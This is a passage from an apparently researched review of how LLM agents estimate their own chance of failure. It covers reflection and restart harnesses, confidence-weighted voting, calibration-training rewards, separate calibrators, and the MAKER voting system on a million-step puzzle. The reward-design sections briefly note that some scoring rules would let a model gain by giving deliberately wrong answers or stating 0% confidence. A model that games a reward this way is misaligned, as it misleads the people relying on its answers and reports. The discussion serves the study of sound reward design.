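The two kinds of task differ in many other ways, and the benchmark has only 89 tasks. Midway forecasts were also much less useful in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, where agents change files too.

Other signals can reveal failure earlier. When a second model, GLM-5.1, checked GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches, its AUROC halfway through was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end of the run, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with 0.93 compared with 0.81. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on the activations of two small models reached 0.86 and 0.81 after one round of TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. TextCraft is very different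 from deep research, but the result suggests that a run can contain early signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence does not reflect.

### Pausing to reflect

A harness can act on confidence during the run or wait until the agent has finished. The method in Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, acts during the run. At each step, the agent proposes an action, gives its confidence and explains its doubts. The harness then works as follows:

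1. If confidence is at or above a threshold, 0.85 by default, it carries out the action.
2. Otherwise, it shows the model its own doubts and asks it to reconsider, sampling three alternatives.
3. It adds up the confidence behind each proposed action and carries out the one with the highest total.
4. It keeps the confidence and the explanation in the agent's history, where they can influence later steps.

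In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. Without this method, it found the bowl on a desk and spent almost the whole run picking it up, putting it down and looking at the desk again. With the method, it noted at the fourth step that it couldn't see a lamp, reconsidered, searched the rest of the room and finished within ten steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks from WebShop, a simulated shopping site:

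| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Vote among six proposals at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Confidence kept in the history, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection on low confidence only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Full method | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflecting only when in doubt worked better than reflecting at every step, as we would expect if needless reviews spoil good decisions. But in the every-step version, the model was only asked to check its action, without the three alternatives or the explanation of its doubts. A fairer test would apply the same reflection at randomly chosen steps.

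The paper reports that the method corrected 14.3% of the basic agent's failures on ALFWorld and spoiled 3.6% of its successes, but these figures are actually shares of all tasks. The basic agent failed 36.4% of tasks, so the method corrected about 39% of the failures and spoiled about 6% of the successes. At this success rate, a review breaks even when the share of failures it corrects is about 1.7 times the share of successes it spoils, and the method's ratio was far higher.

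The choice of threshold greatly affects how often the agent reflects. In a separate ALFWorld test, raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 35.5% to 77.3%, and success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%. Raising it further to 0.95 lowered success to 90.0%. When most steps trigger reflection, confidence does little to narrow down which steps need it. Reflection can also make confidence less informative. Zhang and colleagues found that it often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, because the model's reflection sometimes justified a bad plan.

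The gain on deep research was small. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method raised an existing system's score for written reports from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100, with the same model judging the reports. In this test, the harness used a threshold of 0.95 and checked the research plan before the searches began, so the result is little evidence about the effect of stepping in midway.

### Restarting after a doubtful finish

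*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent finish an attempt before checking its confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the harness accepts the answer. Otherwise the agent starts again, up to a total of ten attempts. If none reaches the threshold, the harness returns the answer with the highest confidence.

The two models tested, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, were badly overconfident. On BrowseComp, answers given with 90% to 94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time. Still, answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, while those above 95% were right more than twice as often as average.

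Ou and colleagues therefore used results on 500 separate questions to set the threshold. They chose the lowest confidence score above which accuracy beat the overall average by at least a given percentage. For example, if the model gets 30% of all questions right and the required improvement is 20%, at least 36% of the answers above the threshold must be right. In their worked examples, the harness retried answers at 82% to 92% confidence and accepted answers at 96% and 97%.

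The method has three versions. The first restarts from scratch, the second gives the agent a summary of its earlier findings, and the third tells the agent that its earlier answers were wrong. In an example of the third, the agent had to identify an architect from clues about his war service and a brutalist building. It named John M. Johansen at 92% confidence and Ilija Arnautović at 85%, after about 60 steps each. Told that both were wrong, it found the correct architect, Raffaele Contigiani, in seven steps, at 97% confidence.

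Ruling out earlier answers is risky because one of them may be right, although the prompt lets the agent return to an answer that turns out to be correct. Ou and colleagues warn that a summary can instead make the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues compared the third version with Zhang and colleagues' reflection method, using two models and all three research benchmarks. With a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate in all six comparisons. However, Li and colleagues set the reflection threshold at 0.8, below both the 0.85 default and the 0.95 that Zhang and colleagues used for research reports. A higher threshold might have helped, but the reflection method would still have relied on confidence scores that were poor predictors of the outcome.

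### What one restart can add

Li and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The agents succeeded in about 38% of runs. With a final-confidence threshold of 0.9, the harness flagged 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs were failures.

Of 100 runs, then, 38 are right and 62 are wrong. The harness flags 0.76 × 62, or about 47, of the wrong ones. Since these make up 88% of all flags, it flags about 53 runs, including 6 that are right. It accepts the remaining 47 runs, of which 32, or 68%, are right.

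Suppose the harness runs the 53 flagged tasks again and keeps the new answers. If the second attempts succeed at the average rate, they produce about 20 right answers (0.38 × 53), and the total rises from 38 to 52. One such restart is unlikely to do better than this, because the flagged tasks are harder than average.

The gain could also be zero. If low confidence showed only that a question was hard, second attempts would succeed about 12% of the time, like the flagged first attempts, and the total would stay at 38. If they succeeded 25% of the time, the total would be about 45. Restarting therefore helps to the extent that low confidence identifies bad attempts as well as hard questions. A high AUROC over a mix of questions doesn't guarantee this, since the ratings in Cao and colleagues' study varied mostly between questions rather than between attempts at the same question.

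The harness can work without calibrated confidence, as long as confidence is generally higher for successful runs than for failed ones and the threshold is suitable. In the runs that Li and colleagues used to measure calibration, final confidence averaged 65%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The expected calibration error was 0.34, the same as the gap between those two figures, which means the agents were overconfident at essentially every confidence level. The choice of threshold matters because at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the harness would catch only 46% of the failures.

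A threshold of 0.9 applied halfway through a run, when the ranking is much worse, would flag about 93 of the 100 runs, including most of the 38 that would succeed.

### Restarts, votes and equal computation

Extra attempts can raise accuracy without any self-knowledge, for example if the agent answers ten times and the harness takes the most common answer. Ou and colleagues compared restarting when confidence is low against both this simple vote and a vote that weights each answer by its stated confidence. In the weighted vote, an answer given by four runs at 95% confidence (a total of 3.8) beats one given by six runs at 50% (3.0). The table shows accuracy, with the average number of attempts in brackets where it varied.

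| Method | gpt-oss, BrowseComp | gpt-oss, BrowseComp-zh | DeepSeek, BrowseComp | DeepSeek, BrowseComp-zh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote of ten | 47.5% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of ten | 52.2% | 53.3% | 38.7% | 59.9% |
| Restart from scratch | 52.1% (3.8) | 51.6% (2.3) | 41.3% (5.7) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| Restart with a summary | 48.7% (3.3) | 49.2% (2.1) | 40.1% (5.6) | 53.4% (3.7) |
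| Restart with earlier answers ruled out | 54.5% (3.9) | 54.0% (2.4) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.3% (3.7) |
| At least one of ten right | 70.3% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 82.0% |

Restarting from scratch beat the majority vote in three of the four columns, with far fewer attempts. It would probably also win those three comparisons at an equal number of attempts, since a vote over four attempts is unlikely to beat a vote over ten. It is less certain how much computation restarting saves. Ou and colleagues don't report smaller votes, and a vote over four or five attempts might be nearly as accurate as a vote over ten. Attempts also differ in length, and the questions that trigger restarts may take longer than average.

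They also didn't test random restarts. Rerunning randomly chosen questions from scratch and keeping the new answers would, on average, leave accuracy at the level of a single attempt, so a harness needs some way to choose between answers to improve accuracy. But telling an agent that its earlier answers are wrong also pushes it to look elsewhere. A control that ruled out answers at random would show how much of the gain comes from that push.

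Comparing the two votes measures the benefit of confidence more cleanly, because both use ten attempts. Weighting by confidence added 4.7, 2.8, 2.0 and 0 points over plain voting. For gpt-oss on BrowseComp, plain voting had already added 13.7 points over a single attempt, so most of the improvement came from making more attempts.

Later work also finds that confidence helps when the number of runs is equal, though not always. *FineVerify* (2026) compared ways of choosing among the same four runs on four search benchmarks. In one method, the model rated each answer by how many of the question's requirements the evidence supported. Choosing by this rating instead of by majority vote raised average accuracy from 60.1% to 64.7% for one model and from 73.1% to 75.2% for another. The rating requires extra computation, so the methods were equal only in the number of runs. In *RE-TRAC* (2026), several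 models gained substantially from picking the highest-confidence answer out of several, but GLM-4.7 gained less. The paper also reports that attempts building on earlier findings did better than independent attempts and used about half the resources.

Confidence drawn from word probabilities is less useful. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of voting among eight runs, using five models and four search benchmarks. Weighting the votes by word probabilities improved on a plain majority by only about 0.9 points on average. One reason is that a phrase copied from a retrieved page gets a high probability whether or not it answers the question. In one model's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, the median run copied 93% of its content from retrieved pages. Such copying gives different attempts at the same question similar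 scores, so the weighted vote is almost the same as a plain one.

Kook and colleagues weighted each run's vote by the share of words in its final answer text that appeared in its best-matching retrieved document. This beat a plain majority vote by about 3.3 points on average. They didn't compare the method with stated confidence, but it requires no self-assessment from the agent, only the harness's record of what the agent retrieved.

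## Training an agent to predict its own failure

The harnesses for research agents relied on the confidence the models already expressed, which was a poor guide until the end of a run. Developers can also train an agent to make better forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. After each action, the agent estimated its chance of completing the task on a scale from 0 to 100.

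### Labels from repeated attempts

Training needs a target for each forecast, but nobody knows the true chance of success halfway through a task. Hathidara took the targets from group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the agent makes several attempts at the same task (six here), and training strengthens what it did in the better ones. Each attempt ends with an outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. That outcome is the target for every step in the attempt, so the targets require no extra work.

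Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. All six start from the same situation, so the first forecast is labeled 1 in two attempts and 0 in four, and the agent scores best on average by stating about 33%. As the attempts diverge, it can score higher by raising its forecast in the ones going well.

For a forecast c, written as a fraction, the reward is

1 − (c − Y)²

This is one minus the Brier score for a single forecast. Let p be the true chance of success. The reward is 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² otherwise, so its expected value is

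p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²]
= 1 − p + 2pc − c²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast c. It is zero when c equals the true probability p, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating p. If p is 0.2, the average reward is 0.84 for a forecast of 20%, 0.75 for 50% and 0.48 for 80%.

In all the live runs, the agent earned this reward along with one for completing the task. Two of the runs also added a small bonus, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), to keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%. The bonus moves the best forecast to (p + 0.2) / 1.4, so an agent with a 6% chance of success should state about 19%. The other two runs rewarded the agent for forecasts that differed from the average for the same task.

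### Training on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained the agent on recordings of its earlier runs in ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (simulated shopping), and TextWorld (text adventure games). Each game had only one recorded attempt, so these labels did not come from repeated attempts. The table shows how well different signals separated steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones, measured by AUROC.

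| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Word probabilities, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

After training, the 10% of steps where the agent was most confident came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step did, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. But on ALFWorld, the untrained model's word probabilities predicted success better than the trained confidence did. A formula using only the step number and output length also outperformed the trained confidence on two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the part of the trained confidence that these two numbers could explain, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 on the three environments,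 so training had added some information beyond step number and output length.

The exact formula for the confidence reward made little difference on WebShop, where six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping margins of error. One formula rewards the agent for exaggerating its confidence towards 0% or 100%, which can ruin calibration but doesn't have to change the ranking that AUROC measures. Training without a confidence reward gave an AUROC of only 0.559.

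### Training the live agent

Hathidara then trained the agent on ALFWorld while it acted and tested it on 128 new tasks. A control run rewarded task success and the correct format for stating confidence, but not accurate forecasts. "Balanced" means successes and failures counted equally in the reward.

| Training | Task success | AUROC, first three steps | ECE, all steps | Success among the most confident 10% of early steps |
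|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.689 | 0.419 | 49.3% |
| Control | 18.8% | 0.708 | 0.429 | 46.5% |
| Brier reward, kept off the extremes | 19.4% | 0.761 | 0.115 | 56.1% |
| The same, balanced | 19.7% | 0.765 | 0.114 | 60.9% |
| Brier reward, spread around the average | 18.9% | 0.790 | 0.054 | 63.5% |
| The same, balanced | 20.3% | 0.737 | 0.053 | 65.7% |

Training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success stayed about the same. The drop in calibration error is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that stated 5% confidence at every step would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.05, the same as the trained agents'. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successes. The untrained agent's confidence averaged 47.5%, and training lowered that average to between 8% and 16%.

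The AUROC over the first three steps is better evidence, and it rose in all four runs. Success among the most confident early steps also rose, clearly in three of the four. Hathidara calculated these success rates from completed runs, so they don't measure what a harness would gain by stopping doubtful runs or handing them over.

### Difficulty, position and foresight

A confidence score can separate successes from failures because some tasks are easier, because some steps come at a point in the run that reveals more about the outcome, or because some attempts are going better than others. Only the last requires foresight about the particular attempt. Hathidara measured these three effects separately.

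On ALFWorld, a step's position in a run strongly predicts whether the run will succeed. Successful attempts finish early, so a late step usually belongs to a failed one. Ranking steps by number alone, with earlier steps rated more likely to succeed, gave an AUROC of 0.817 over whole runs, higher than any of the trained agents achieved. Within the first three steps, this ranking was no better than guessing, so the results from those steps are more informative.

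To isolate the effect of task difficulty, Hathidara replaced each forecast with the agent's average early confidence on that task. The AUROC was already 0.825 before training and rose to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant.

To isolate foresight, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the main test, and no run passed it. The test was weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. On those tasks, the AUROC fell slightly in every run, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

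The agent therefore learned mainly which tasks it would fail, and learned to recognise them sooner. Before training, in one check that always used the model's most likely output, it reported exactly 50% confidence after its first action on all 64 tasks. After training, its confidence at that point had an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.700, even though it had not yet seen the result of any action.

The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward favours low confidence at every step, including the first. The agent learns from these failures that the task is hard, but it can't learn from them how to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

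The forecasts are therefore better suited to handing over hard tasks than to restarting bad attempts. But even for choosing tasks, the agent had much of the benefit before training. The untrained agent succeeded on 55.7% of the quarter of tasks it was most confident about. If each success earned a dollar and each failure cost a dollar, attempting 100 tasks would lose about $60, while attempting only the 25 it was most confident about would earn about $3. When Hathidara kept the more confident half of the tasks, the untrained agent succeeded on 36.2% and the trained ones on 34.9% to 36.2%.

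These figures average confidence over several attempts at each task, but a harness may have only one attempt. When each attempt was scored separately from its first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.798 by between 0.05 and 0.10 in the three runs with reported changes. Training therefore seems more useful to a harness that has only the start of a single attempt.

Foresight may have improved in TextWorld, but the evidence is weak. The AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.265 at the first step, but over the first three steps it rose only from 0.476 to 0.506, which is still about chance, and the control reached 0.517.

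These results come from a small model on simple tasks. An ALFWorld attempt lasts at most 30 steps, and the agent picks each action from a list of permitted ones. Hathidara trained each live version once, so luck may explain some of the differences between them. A 14-billion-parameter model also improved, from 0.697 to 0.729, but the change was within the margin of error. Hathidara did not compare the agent with a program that predicts difficulty from the task description. Such a program might have found the same hard tasks, so it is unclear how much the agent learned about itself.

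### Does calibration raise success?

A better forecast could improve an agent's work, or it could only make the good results easier to pick out. On ALFWorld, task success stayed near 20%, so any benefit has to come from picking out the good results. In TextWorld, success rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, but the reward for completing tasks could explain that increase without better calibration.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the question more directly on single questions. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), also trains Qwen2.5-7B. The model answers a question, discusses what might be wrong with its answer and states its confidence c. Its reward is

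Y − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the model states the true probability p that its answer is right, the calibration term subtracts p(1 − p) on average, so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0 for a deliberate mistake.

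The proof doesn't work for every scoring rule. The logarithmic score, another common choice, has no limit on its penalty. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.23, so the deliberate mistake would earn a higher reward.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. They trained one set of models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics.

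| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR and ordinary training both raised accuracy by more than 16 points, but RLCR's reward for calibration contributed nothing to that gain. The reward made the model's confidence informative, whereas after ordinary training that confidence was no better than guessing. On other datasets, RLCR was 2.3 points more accurate than ordinary training after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points less accurate after training on mathematics, so it didn't consistently improve accuracy there either.

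Better confidence estimates did help the RLCR model choose among its own answers. When it answered each question several times, weighting each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it gave higher average accuracy than a plain majority vote.

RLCR also made responses longer, because the model wrote out its doubts. On HotpotQA, responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Without the written doubts, the RLCR-trained model used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 0.09, still far below the 0.37 after ordinary training.

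A stronger version of the claim is that models learn a task better if they also learn to judge how well they are doing it. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) start from this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their models attach a confidence score to each sentence of an answer. The score should match how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, whether or not the answer is true. The model also predicts how well its scores will match this consistency. Training already favours responses with better-than-average matches, and the new method gives these responses extra weight if the prediction was accurate.

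| Model | Measure | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 31% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Match with consistency | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | Match with consistency | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The paper's headline claim is an improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure is Qwen3-8B's rise from 0.51 to 0.83 in the match between confidence and consistency. Accuracy changed by +1 and −2 points, even though training also rewarded correct answers. Liu and colleagues therefore show that self-judgment can help a model learn to report its uncertainty, a metacognitive skill, but not that it helps the model solve problems.

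None of these methods trains the agent to act usefully on its doubts. Rewarding the agent for asking questions on HiL-Bench did, and the agent completed more tasks.

### What the training teaches

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that models trained to predict whether they knew an answer partly generalised to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tends to follow consistency more than accuracy on unfamiliar subjects, which may explain the poor calibration.

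Yax and colleagues calculated accuracy and consistency from the probabilities that a model gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. Accuracy is the probability given to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is about 0.88, so a forecaster that relies on consistency will be confident in a wrong answer.

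Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, a probe's forecasts had a correlation of 0.73 on test questions. Some of that rise may come from using a probe instead of asking the model how confident it is.

Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts matched its accuracy more closely on familiar subjects than on unfamiliar ones. After training on medical questions, its forecasts on medical topics it had not practised had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and they were far too high on many questions that it reliably got wrong. In arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the arithmetic test was easy multiplication, and the training had included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. When models trained on arithmetic forecast their results on science or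 medical questions, their forecasts also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

Yax and colleagues liken tracking accuracy to the knowledge of an outside observer, who learns from past results which topics a model is good at. Tracking consistency is closer to introspection because it uses the model's own state on the current question. A harness can record past results without training the model, so the model is better placed to supply information about consistency.

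The experiment used small models that answered questions without reasoning, so its results may not apply to agents that can gather evidence as they work. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that an agent trained to predict its own failures at household chores would recognise its failures at office work.

Researchers could also train a model to predict only how its behavior differs from that of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes such a method for yes-or-no questions, in which the model learns to predict how much more or less often it answers "yes" than a typical model does. An agent could learn to predict something similar, for example how much more often it fails a task than other agents do. This would separate self-knowledge from a general sense of which tasks are hard.

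### Training a separate calibrator

A developer can also train a separate program to predict the agent's success, leaving the agent unchanged. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* turns the record of a finished run into 48 numbers, calculated mostly from the probabilities the agent assigned to the words it wrote. These numbers describe how the agent's confidence changed between steps, how unstable it was within each step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. A logistic regression, the same simple model used in the When2Tool probe, converts them into a probability of success.

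| Test | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibrator removed nearly all the calibration error but was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. As with Hathidara's agent, the calibrator seems to have learned mostly how often the agent fails.

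The calibrator needs little training data. On the factual questions, it worked with 100 to 400 recorded runs and gave steadier results than neural networks trained on the same data. It also requires no change to the agent, so it can't affect the agent's performance.

Calibrators have the same trouble with unfamiliar tasks as the trained models. One trained on simple factual questions did as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA (both had an AUROC of about 0.73). But on GPQA its AUROC was 0.629, and its calibration error was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA. On GAIA, a calibrator trained on a mix of datasets had a lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA (0.118 compared with 0.142), but the GAIA-trained one distinguished successes from failures better, with an AUROC of 0.686 compared with 0.647.

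Damani and colleagues also tried a separate forecaster, a second 7-billion-parameter model that read each answer. In mathematics, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. On datasets outside the training subject, RLCR's own confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 compared with at most 0.60 after training on HotpotQA, and 0.60 compared with at most 0.57 after training on mathematics. Training the model to judge itself therefore has some advantage on unfamiliar questions, but a separate model can do as well or better on familiar ones.

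The timing of a confidence estimate also affects how a harness can use it. The calibrator in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* estimates confidence from a finished run, so a harness can use it to decide whether to accept the result or try again. Hathidara's agent gives its forecast after one action, so a harness can stop a likely failure before most of the work is done.

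## Reliability without self-assessment: a million-step puzzle solved by voting

A harness can also make an agent reliable on long tasks without asking how confident it is. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model make 1,048,575 moves in a row without a mistake, although roughly one in a thousand of its individual replies was wrong. If their method worked for long tasks in general, agents could complete them reliably without self-knowledge.

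### One move at a time

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. In earlier research, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

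Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, prompts the model for one move at a time. Each call includes only the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, unless the previous move was of that disk, in which case the model should make the only legal move of another disk. The model outputs its move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to the next call.

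For each move, the harness collects replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. It throws away replies that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. The model never gives a confidence score.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for the right answer. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. It has some number *n* of wrong votes and n + k right ones, so its probability is

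p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n

Swapping every vote produces a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k)

The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever *n* is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such partner, so the totals have the same ratio. Since one of the two answers eventually wins,

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

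The chance of a perfect run is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. For a million moves with *p* at 0.99, the results are:

| Lead required | Average replies per move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10,000 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 102 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more replies and nearly triples the chance of success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a lead of five would give a 90% chance of a perfect run over a billion moves. By comparison, a single self-check that caught 90% of the model's mistakes would leave about 1,000 wrong moves in a million.

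### The run itself

The researchers first tested several models on a random sample of moves and calculated the cheapest way to get a 95% chance of a perfect run. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes, but gpt-4.1-mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but its hosting service was less reliable.

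For gpt-4.1-mini, the calculation gave a required lead of three votes, which implies an error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36% per move. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. The full run took more than three million replies and had no wrong moves.

One perfect run can't confirm a 95% success rate, but the voting also went as the theory predicted, with the number of undecided moves falling exponentially after the first three rounds.

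### Mistakes that repeat

The formula assumes that errors are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. That rules out widespread repeated errors, but the sample had only about a 1% chance of including any particular move, so it could easily have missed a few moves that the model consistently gets wrong.

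The full run contained some correlated errors. The first two votes were both wrong on well over the one or two moves expected from independent errors, at least before the harness discarded long and badly formatted replies. Discarding them removed some of these repeated errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and in one of them the model misread which disks it could move and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of space.

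The hardest move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won. Some replies read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which is illegal. These replies recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the harness counted them as different answers and split their votes.

Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes on average and a single wrong answer gets the rest, the right one wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes and 2% of the time when it is ten. One such move would probably have made the whole run fail, however well the model did on the others.

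### Work that doesn't divide

MAKER also depends on dividing the task into very small steps. Two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly, and long replies seldom do. With *p* at 0.99 and the same required lead, the total cost is about 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per reply as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000. In much agent work, two correct replies would contain different text or code, so the harness would need another way to check whether answers agree.

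The strategy in the prompt also tells the model how to solve the whole puzzle. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could follow it. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can devise one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company where most of the researchers work, calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning and verification for later work.

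In a small experiment in the paper's appendix, agents proposed ways to split multiplication problems into simpler ones and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This shows that voting can also help with choosing the steps, though there are well-known ways to break multiplication into steps.

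The work of fixing a software bug is harder to divide into steps in advance, because the next step often depends on what the last one revealed. If an agent misunderstands the bug, its replies may agree on every step of a useless repair.

### A confidence score in the harness

MAKER measures uncertainty without relying on the model's self-assessment. If the right answer and its rival start out equally plausible, and each vote is correct with probability *p*, the odds that the leading answer is right are (*p* / (1 − *p*)) raised to the power of its lead in votes. With *p* at 0.99, a lead of one means 99% confidence, and a lead of two means 99.99%. Requiring a lead of *k* therefore sets a minimum level of confidence for acting. The method comes from the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that collects evidence until it strongly favours one hypothesis.

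This uncertainty estimate saves computation. The harness needs an average of 4.08 replies per move for a 99% chance of a perfect run. It would need nine if it collected the same number for every move, or about five if it stopped as soon as one answer had five votes.

The estimate can also be overconfident. If *p* is 0.99, a lead of three gives the same odds after 3 votes as after 17. But a 10–7 vote would be very unlikely if *p* were 0.99, so *p* must be lower for that move. If it is 0.6, a lead of three gives only 77% confidence. A better harness would require a larger lead when the vote is close, or pass the move to a stronger model.

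The harness therefore needs a reasonably accurate success rate, which Meyerson and colleagues got by testing the model on moves with known answers. Like the router in Wang's experiment, MAKER is evidence that an agent doesn't have to judge itself, but not that a system can ignore uncertainty. Its votes measure consistency, the same signal that the models in Yax and colleagues' study learned to report, and the votes and the reports miss the same mistakes.

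### Tests, validators and second opinions

An outside check that recognises right answers is better than a vote. With a perfect checker, the harness can retry until an answer passes, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average. At *p* = 0.99, retrying takes 1.01 attempts per step, compared with 4.08 for voting. At *p* = 0.1, retrying still finds the right answer in ten attempts on average, while voting would almost certainly choose the wrong answer if the wrong replies agreed.

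Formal proof checkers come close to this ideal. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the model's confidence in the proof doesn't matter. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Software tests are less complete because they check only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

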